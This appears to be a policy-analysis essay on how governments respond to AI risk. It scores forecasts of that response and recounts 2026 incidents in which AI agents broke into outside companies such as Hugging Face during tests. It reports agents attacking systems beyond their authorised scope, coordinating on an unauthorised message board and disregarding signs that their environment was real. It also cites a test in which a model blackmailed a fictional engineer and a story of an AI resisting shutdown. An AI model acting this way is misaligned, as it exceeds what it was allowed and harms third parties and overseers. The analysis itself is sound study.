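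But people may also learn from a warning shot that AI is less likely to be safe. When *p* falls to 10%, as in the third row, the expected prize no longer covers the cost of deployment, and leading becomes the worse choice. Tan does not discuss this case, but it follows from his equations. It offers limited comfort, because countries stop racing only when their confidence in safety falls below *I*/*V*. If the prize were worth a hundred times the cost, a country would race until it thought the chance of safety was under 1%.

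The result also depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the country does not. The comparison leaves out the possibility that both wait, which would give each country 0 in the example, better than any payoff in the table. Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, include that possibility in their model and reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while his describes countries already in one.

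Neither model settles which of the two fits the United States and China. If their leaders think the other side cannot be stopped, Tan's model applies and a bigger disaster will not deter them. If they can watch each other well enough to see that both are waiting, the RAND model is closer. A warning shot might then help by making both governments willing to accept inspections. Tan thinks inspections would calm the race while AGI is still far off, but could set off a sprint near the end, when the country that is behind sees that it is about to lose.

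He also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower were guaranteed half of the value, no prize would be large enough to make leading worthwhile. In the example with *D* at 10, a guaranteed share of about 45% would be enough to keep either country from deploying before deployment was in their joint interest. A government could also require developers to deposit money that they would lose if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. That penalty would fall only on the leader, so it would not cancel out. Governments can impose such rules on companies in their own country far more easily than on each other, so the model's implications are less discouraging for a race between companies than for one between states.

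Tan says the model fits the acceleration of AI development in 2024 and 2025, when experts were warning of extinction. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that most of the people in charge did not believe the warnings.

### Which features AI incidents have

The amount of harm is a poor predictor of action in these cases. Three Mile Island changed American regulation without injuring anyone, while the murder of 20 children did not lead to broader background checks. Action was more likely when an organised group already had a proposal and when the remedy placed little burden on those who had to accept it. A clear cause helped, mainly because it made the issue harder for opponents to contain. These few cases, all well known, cannot show how much each feature matters.

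AI incidents now have some of these features. When a company reports that its own model broke into somebody else's computers, as several did in 2026, there is little doubt about the cause. Campaigners and researchers are ready to use such an event, and they have proposals, from testing requirements to the AI Kill Switch Act. But they face a rich industry with strong reasons to limit its effect on policy.

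Those proposals differ in cost. Requiring companies to test their models and report incidents is cheap, like requiring lifeboats, and even a modest incident could be enough to get such a rule passed. Halting the development of more capable models would cost the companies, their investors and their users a great deal. Judging by the cases here, a single incident would rarely bring about a halt unless opposition had been building for years or the country could easily do without the technology.

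An international agreement looks even harder. AI systems can cause harm in any country, but so far they have harmed too few people for foreign governments to treat an incident as their own problem, the way Sweden treated Chernobyl. No international body for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical staff, legal experience and the trust of rival powers. Governments could reach an agreement without such a body, as they did after the *Titanic*, but that agreement took 21 months even though almost nobody opposed its rules.

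## How forecasts of the response to AI have fared since 2022

Several people have published forecasts of how society will react to AI, and some are now old enough to score against what governments did up to the end of 2025.

### Whether people would forget an AI disaster within a week

Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *The next decades might be wild*, imagined the years to 2050 as a story. In the 2030s, hackers steal a drug company's AI system for designing medicines and publish it. Someone uses the system to make a pathogen, which they release at Dubai airport, killing about 1,000 people. The outbreak ends only because the disease kills its victims before they can spread it widely. No government passes a major law in response, and after a week the news has moved on. Elsewhere, a medical AI breaks into a cluster of computers and resists shutdown until people destroy the whole facility. Hobbhahn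 wrote that people would forget such incidents as quickly as an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam.

Schubert objected in a comment that an oil spill is a familiar kind of accident, so it does not usually make people expect many others. He thought harm from a new, poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would alarm them much more. Slovic's findings on accidents with unfamiliar technologies support this view.

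In a longer reply, Schubert disagreed with Hobbhahn on three separate points. He expected the public to worry more, thought governments were stronger relative to companies, and doubted that their response would be as badly misdirected as Hobbhahn described. He pointed out that public worry has little to do with the competence of governments, yet Hobbhahn was more pessimistic about both. Sleepwalk bias would produce this pattern, although Hobbhahn had little confidence in the details of his story and offered it partly as an exercise.

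Oil spills are also a poor example of disasters that people forget. The *Exxon Valdez* spill led to a major law. The *Deepwater Horizon* spill in 2010 stayed in the news for all 87 days that the well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico, and it led the American government to break up the agency that regulated offshore drilling. But Congress passed no major new law on drilling safety, so Hobbhahn's comparison is partly right.

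In part of his story, the public is alarmed and demands regulation of AI companies, much as it did of banks after 2008. But governments fear losing tax revenue and pass laws that achieve almost nothing.

No AI incident before the end of 2025 was as serious as the ones Hobbhahn described, so his main forecast remains untested. Responses to smaller harms give some support to Schubert's view. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. His mother sued the company that ran it and spoke in favour of a California bill on companion chatbots, which became law in October 2025. In May 2025 the TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime to publish someone's intimate images without their consent, including images made with AI. The House of Representatives passed it 409 to 2.

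But legislators could treat these harms as new forms of old problems, child safety and sexual abuse. A closer parallel to Hobbhahn's rogue systems came in May 2025, when Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test. Newspapers covered the story widely, but legislators passed no law specifically in response. The lack of a law is weak evidence for Hobbhahn's forecast, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic had designed the test to provoke such behaviour.

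### Barnett's case against an inattentive humanity

On 1 November 2023, the first day of an international AI safety summit in Britain, Matthew Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that many stories about AI catastrophe relied on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which societies would fail to notice the danger or do little about it. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had shown this assumption to be false. (He is not the Barnett who proposed an "Off Switch" with Scher.)

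Two days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Barnett also cited the summit, a congressional hearing, heavy media coverage, an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the AI scientists' statement warning of extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He reasoned that governments would do more once the effects were larger.

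He gave three reasons to expect this:

1. People think ahead, and they often take advice from well-informed experts.
2. AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to study each model and demonstrate how it can fail.
3. People naturally care about not being killed by AI.

The second reason is the usual reply to the fire-alarm argument. If that reason is wrong, the other two may not help much, because experts would have nothing to show anyone.

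Barnett also estimated a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. A deceptive model might behave well in tests while hiding other aims. The rules he had in mind could require developers to test a model in a simulated environment, question it after altering its weights, inspect its internal workings for hidden motives, or have a second model look for lies. He did not claim that any of these methods would be foolproof.

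If transformative AI arrived before 2035, his range rose to between 75% and 94%. The two ranges together imply a third estimate. Taking their midpoints, 75% and 84.5%, and supposing that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by then, the chance of such rules without it, *x*, satisfies

0.5 × 84.5% + 0.5 × *x* = 75%

which gives *x* = 65.5%. With these figures, Barnett would expect rules on deception to be more likely than not even if AI progress disappointed everyone.

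In April 2024, Barnett repeated in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that society would probably respond strongly to AI by default. By then, this was one of his reasons for being less inclined to support heavy regulation.

### How others read the events of 2023

Sammy Martin, who had collected the COVID-19 forecasts, replied to Barnett that AI governance had so far gone much better than some people expected, at the 98th percentile of the outcomes they had thought possible. For him it was only slightly better than expected, at around the 60th percentile. A single 98th-percentile result could be chance, but a group of forecasters who shared the more pessimistic expectations would have been badly surprised.

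Martin thought that some people who already saw AI's importance in 2021 had misread governments' inaction. They concluded that governments were incapable of acting, but in his view officials simply had not yet understood the evidence. He noted that Britain's new AI Safety Institute already planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, even though nobody had yet caught a model doing so in earnest. The plan was good evidence that at least one government took deception seriously, but it did not show that the tests would work or that anyone would have to act on the results.

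Another commenter, Harrison Durland, wanted to know how often political talk of this kind leads to real action, and suggested collecting case studies to find out. He worried that governments would delay their plans, weaken them or divert them towards lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis.

Others thought governments had not shown they were serious at all. One participant in the online discussion *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* argued that people who took the danger seriously would say what evidence could justify building larger models, whereas developers were offering to say when they would pause. Greg Colbourn, commenting on Barnett's post, worried that the summit had not even considered a moratorium.

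These writers agreed about most of the facts but disagreed about how much government action would be enough, largely because they disagreed about how hard it is to make AI safe. Someone who thinks only a worldwide halt can prevent extinction will count a reporting requirement as a failure, while someone who expects safety to be manageable may count it as a good start. A fair score therefore has to compare what governments did with what a forecaster said they would do, whether or not it was enough.

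### Retreat in Washington

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The commerce department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them.

It was easy to foresee that the order might be revoked. Congress had not written it into law, and the Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal it. Few Americans chose their president because of AI policy, so the reversal is weak evidence of how worried the public was. But an unconditional forecast of regulation has to account for elections decided by other issues.

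Some of the institutions created in 2023 survived. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a month later, in its AI plan, it told the centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Downs described a similar pattern, in which organisations created during a surge of public attention remain after the attention fades.

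Congress still had not passed a general law on AI. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* described federal policy in 2025 as a mix of executive actions, narrow bills and state initiatives. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reported that in early December, the initiative's forecasters saw a 1% chance of a law that substantively regulated AI before the end of the year. No such law passed, but this was easy to predict with only 26 days left.

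Some federal politicians also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Supporters failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill in the autumn, and on 11 December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal any of those laws by itself.

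### California, Europe and the summits

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and so might give the public false confidence.

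Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that also focuses on the largest developers. It requires them to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It has no audit or shutdown requirement.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the act originally covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications, and legislators added a section on models after the release of ChatGPT. The act entered into force in August 2024, and duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

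In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards they needed were not ready. The proposal left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that legislators never adapted the act's definition of a "serious incident" to these models. The definition requires harm, such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure, so a model's failed attempt to escape would probably not count.

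The tone of international summits changed faster than laws did. At the British summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say in advance which risks they would consider intolerable. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 dealt mainly with investment and access to AI. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement, and days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

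### Whether rules tightened as AI improved

Barnett expected regulations to become stricter and broader as AI became more capable. AI improved greatly between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Companies released models that could reason through hard problems at length, and then agents that could work on a task for an hour or more.

| Government | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
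| United States (federal) | Developers had to report very large training runs | No such duty, and an order to challenge state laws | Looser |
| California | No law on frontier models | SB 53 signed | Stricter |
| European Union | AI Act agreed but not in force | Duties on general-purpose models apply, with a delay proposed for other rules | Stricter |
| Britain | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing, with a promised bill still missing | Little change |
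| China | Rules on generative AI | The same rules, plus compulsory labels on AI-generated content | Stricter |

Three of the five became stricter, so the assumption that people would not pay attention did badly. Anyone who expected that no government would impose binding rules on AI developers until a disaster happened was wrong.

But the table does not show that better AI caused stricter rules. The same models were available in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels, so improvements in AI cannot explain why the three moved in different directions. Who held office and what they wanted from the AI industry mattered more. The federal government also deserves more weight than its one row of five, because most of the leading developers are American, although California's law covers most of the same companies.

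Barnett was forecasting a trend over a decade or more, and the economic effects of AI were still small in 2025, so nothing that had happened by then refutes him. But he had presented the events of 2023 as "clear signs" of where policy was heading, and the most prominent of them, Biden's order, was revoked within fifteen months. Durland's worry held up better, since the EU proposed delays and California passed a weaker law than the one its governor had vetoed.

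The forecast about deception is still unresolved. SB 53 comes close to fulfilling it, because developers must report when a model, outside a test, deceives them to escape their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But developers have to report only what they find, and the law does not require any particular method of looking for deception. Barnett wrote "in the United States" but did not say in the post whether a state law would count.

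In February 2026, a related question listed on Manifold's page for *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* showed an 82% chance that the US would adopt rules before 2035 with mechanisms for uncovering AI deception. People on Manifold bet mostly with play money. The figure falls within Barnett's range, but it deserves little weight because a bettor who thinks it is wrong may have to wait nine years to profit.

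Other prices on the same page are hard to reconcile. Bettors gave a 23% chance that the federal government would impose a new AI safety requirement in 2026, but an 82% chance that the United States would require testing of frontier models by 2028. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, and a testing rule would count as a safety requirement, the chance of having no such rule must fall from 77% at the end of 2026 to 18% at the end of 2028. If there is no rule by the end of 2026, that requires about a 52% chance of one in 2027, and the same chance in 2028 if there is still none. This is more than double the figure for 2026. Bettors may have expected policy to change suddenly, or there may have been too few of them to keep the prices consistent. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the 2026 chance only slightly higher in May, at 26%.

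### Who produced the response of 2023

Barnett thought the timing of the 2023 response suggested that its main cause was impressive language models, rather than any special effort by effective altruists. Several readers disagreed. In a comment on the post, Ulrik Horn suggested that politicians were acting partly because of years of funding and work by people worried about AI. He noted that two organisations concerned with extinction, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, ranked above the much older Chatham House in a survey of think tanks working on AI.

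Siebe Rozendal doubted the ranking, since several obscure institutes had also done well in it, but he agreed with the general point. He thought advocates had worked out the arguments and made them respectable, so famous scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton could easily read them and speak openly.

Barnett's evidence supports these critics more than he allowed. He cited the letter calling for a pause and the scientists' statement as signs that society was responding by itself, but the Future of Life Institute organised the letter and the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. Both are advocacy groups worried about extinction.

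But advocates had tried before with much less success. In 2015 thousands of people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on keeping AI beneficial, but no government passed a law in response. Eight years later the institute had more effect, probably because by then politicians had used ChatGPT. The most plausible explanation is that language models gave politicians a reason to listen when advocates already had a case to make, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

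Rules in China and Europe are the best evidence that governments regulate AI without much pressure from people worried about extinction. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, its rules on synthetic media in January 2023, and its rules on generative AI that August. Chinese officials mainly wanted to control information and keep public order. The rules on generative AI require security assessments for some services, which suggests that any government that distrusts a model will readily think of testing it before release. A Chinese standards committee had mentioned the risk of self-improving algorithms in 2019, so officials had not entirely ignored the larger dangers.

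The European Commission also drafted its AI Act with ordinary harms in mind, such as discrimination and unsafe products. The section on general-purpose models, added later, is harder to classify. ChatGPT made it more urgent, but the Future of Life Institute had urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI since 2021, and some governments had begun drafting such rules before ChatGPT existed.

The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws is another sign of a broad response. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, children's advocates and musicians had opposed the ban, most of them to protect children, artists' voices or their states' powers. People worried about extinction also opposed it but could not have produced that majority alone.

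Laws aimed at preventing catastrophe came from a narrower set of advocates. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety, sponsored both that bill and SB 53. Without such groups, California would probably still have passed laws on chatbots and fake images, but it would have been much less likely to require developers to report models that deceive them.

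### What counts as a response by default

The claim that forecasters suffer from sleepwalk bias does not depend on who produced the response, because advocates are part of the society whose behaviour forecasters are trying to predict. Someone who worked to get AI regulated while predicting that nobody would regulate it may have overlooked the effects of her own work.

Anyone deciding what to do about AI needs to know whether a response would come by default, that is, without further effort from the people already worried about catastrophe. Suppose the chance of strict rules is 80% if those people keep campaigning. If it would be 75% without them, they could safely work on something else. If it would be only 30%, stopping would lower the chance by 50 percentage points. As long as everyone expected the campaign to continue, an unconditional forecast would be 80% in both cases. A record of strict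 rules passed while advocates were campaigning would also fit either case.

A critic made a similar complaint about Barnett's Manifold question, which asked what would happen rather than what would happen if advocates did not intervene. Barnett replied that predicting the outcome without advocates was of little value, because they would almost certainly intervene. That is a good reason for a bettor to ignore that scenario, but Barnett was also advising advocates to do less general campaigning and concentrate on making regulation well designed, partly because he feared hasty and badly informed rules. Advocates who took this advice because regulation seemed certain to come anyway would need to know how much of it depended on the campaigning they were about to give up.

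## The AI break-ins of 2026 and the political response

In the summer of 2026, AI models from four leading developers attacked real companies without being instructed to. Until then, forecasters could only guess how governments would react to such attacks. Nobody died, but politicians reacted far more strongly than the damage alone would explain. By early December, however, their reaction had produced neither a US federal law nor a treaty.

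### A restricted model in April

In April Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. These organisations could use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence was less clear on how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

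Anthropic restricted the model because of a measured ability, before anyone had used the model to do harm, which is what optimists hope developers will do. But the restriction was voluntary and gave defenders a head start of only roughly two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could not have given defenders much longer by itself, because a lead of seven months over the trend in April implies that other developers would catch up by about November.

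### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model's hacking ability, and Hugging Face was not part of the test. According to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI published a technical report in late August, and outside auditors from the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published their own. The auditors found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face.

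Solender and Curi (2026) point out in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* that the auditors' investigation was incomplete and limited in scope. OpenAI had also removed details from its own report. Outsiders know much more about this incident than about most laboratory failures, but because of these gaps they still depend on the company for some of the most important facts, such as what its staff did after they noticed that the agents had gone astray.

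Similar incidents at other companies soon came to light. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

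People disagreed about what the Hugging Face breach meant, as Gwern Branwen's account of warning shots would predict. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" to the world, Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI*. A company spokesperson described it to Kapko as a warning about increasingly capable AI "across the industry", which also spreads the blame beyond OpenAI. In late October the journalist Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the alarm had been excessive. He thought OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and they had simply followed a logical path to an outside server. He also thought too many observers had accepted an account that flattered the industry by making its products seem powerful.

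Higgins's explanation counts against the agents having had malicious aims, but it is less reassuring about control. People who worry about losing control of AI mostly expect competent systems to pursue ordinary goals in ways their developers failed to block, and a poorly restricted agent that reaches somebody else's server is a mild case of that. The disagreement is about whether restrictions will improve as fast as agents do, and one breach cannot settle it.

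### The first week

On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, the White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. They had probably prepared much of the bill before the disclosure, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would suggest, because two days is hardly enough time to draft it from nothing.

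The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, describes the bill as one of the few bipartisan attempts to restrain frontier AI, but notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power, a drawback for some of the bill's likely supporters.

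Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out the bill's main terms. The law would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developers would have to report incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for a company that ignored an emergency order.

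A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system ($500 million / 365), so the higher fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $30 billion a year, or $82 million a day, the same fine would take about a quarter of its revenue. That would be painful, but a developer that thought it was about to win a race might pay it.

The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. An incident would count only if it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and this breach began during a test. The law would also cover only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model. Even after release, a new model has no revenue from the previous year, so each generation might be exempt for its first year unless regulators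 treated it as part of an older system. Committees can fix such gaps, but these matter because all the break-ins that companies disclosed that summer occurred during tests.

On 28 July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The signatories argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to control the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

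The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, a milder version of the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher proposed. Some of the press made the statement sound stronger. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development.

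One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Yudkowsky similarly thought that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge.

### September

The reaction grew again in September, prompted by a resignation at Anthropic. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research there and at OpenAI, said publicly that he was leaving because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His post spread widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that safeguards for superintelligence were lacking and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

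Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an investigation into OpenAI. He called its handling of the breach "reckless" because staff had not done more to stop the agents once they knew what was happening, and he sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October. His letter cited the new evidence in OpenAI's report and the researchers' warnings about extinction. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of its models. Senator Bernie Sanders had announced that week that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes all three moves.

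Hawley announced his investigation seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and only two days after Coxon's resignation. The breach alone might have led to the same inquiry later, but the timing suggests that it mattered a great deal when people who build AI said publicly what the breach meant.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, all agreed that the pace should slow. Their endorsements came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

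They did not set a limit on the pace of development, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in limiting themselves. Within days, others in the technology industry objected to a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Tan's model of a race would predict China's objection. If a slowdown preserves the leader's advantage, the country in second place has reason to suspect a trick, even if the leader is sincere.

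In November Anthropic released a stronger public model, Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders cannot know what the company would otherwise have released, or when, so the release does not prove that it had failed to slow down. For the same reason, nobody outside the companies can easily check whether a voluntary slowdown is happening.

### Stalemate in Congress and a change of tone from the president

Congress had little time left before the November elections. On 14 September, CBS News reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the coming recess until members had passed safeguards (*As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Members had already introduced dozens of AI bills, some of them meant to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By the end of the month, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and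 Everett and Gold doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the elections (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

President Trump was one obstacle. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited his opposition to regulation as part of the background to Congress's failure to agree. He sounded more worried by 4 October, when he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that his government opposed "any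 form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The president's language therefore changed quite a lot in two months, but his position on binding rules barely changed. Someone who predicted that he would take the danger more seriously and then support strict rules would so far have been right only about the first part.

Congress's failure had other causes too. It has a long record of not regulating technology. In 2024, a Senate working group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little in response. A bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, blames committees that each want to lead. If that is right, some members who favoured a law in principle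 helped to delay it.

Members of Congress also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bill with sponsors from both parties, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A 19 November outline from one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, would instead keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. California already has binding rules, so a weak federal law that displaced them could leave developers with fewer duties than they had before the break-ins.

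### Appeals abroad

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

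Governments would also have to decide which incidents to treat as international, since a promise to share alerts means little until the signatories agree on what should trigger one. In April, before the break-ins, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that no working criteria existed for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national authorities, and proposed some.

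### What had become binding by December

The table gives the legal position in the first days of December 2026.

| Date | Who acted | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | White House | Monitoring of the breach | None |
| 23 July | Representatives Lieu and Moran | AI Kill Switch Act | None yet; the bill was still in committee |
| 28 July | AI company employees | *Pacing the Frontier* | None; a request to the government |
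| September | Senator Sanders | Plan to ban superintelligent AI | None; a proposal |
| 10 September | Senators Hawley and Van Hollen | Questions to OpenAI and a request for access | A letter cannot compel an answer, though a subpoena could |
| 12 September | Heads of four AI developers | Support for a slower pace | None; voluntary |
| 4 October | President Trump | AI task force | No new duties for developers |
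| 3 November | Local voters | Measures against data centres | Local restrictions, which vary from place to place |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Paris Call | None; voluntary |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General | Appeal for a global framework | None |

Developers had binding duties in 2026, but under laws that California and the European Union had passed earlier. Those laws were poorly suited to the break-ins. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, and California's rule on deceptive models applies only outside tests.

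The Kill Switch Act could still pass. Lieu said on 9 November that Congress could pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. If it has not passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lieu would then be in a better position, because House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, have elected him to their fourth-highest post. He would still need the Senate's agreement and, unless Congress overrode a veto, the president's.

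### What voters acted on

On 3 November American voters restricted AI indirectly. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided against the centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

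Congress was also closer to acting on the cost of AI than on the risk of catastrophe. In late September, the only AI measure it could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on how data centres affect household electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026).

The votes on data centres are weaker evidence than they look that Americans care more about their bills than about extinction. No ballot included a question about extinction, and a town that can refuse a building has no power to order tests of a model in San Francisco. Someone who feared losing control of AI would also have had reason to vote against a data centre, and the results don't show how many people voted for that reason rather than because they disliked the noise.

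Most residents also give up little when their town refuses a data centre. The town may lose some tax revenue and a few jobs, but they can still use AI that runs elsewhere. They would give up much more if the development of more capable models were halted. The votes therefore fit the pattern in earlier disasters, where remedies that required little sacrifice passed more easily.

A survey that asked the same voters about both kinds of measure would be better evidence, as would a comparison with votes on warehouses that used as much land and power as data centres. If towns rejected warehouses just as often, AI had little to do with the rejections. On present evidence, cost and nuisance were probably the main motives, though fear of AI may well have added votes. Campaigners chose to argue about cost and nuisance, and polls show much stronger feelings about local data centres than about AI in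 general.

### The breach as a warning shot

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* left autonomous rogue systems to future work, so the scores below are judgements made with its eight criteria.

| Criterion | Hugging Face breach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened, and similar incidents followed |
| Timely | Probably | People could still prevent something worse |
| Visceral | No | It hurt nobody and left daily life unchanged |
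| Sudden | Yes | One disclosure revealed it, though details took weeks |
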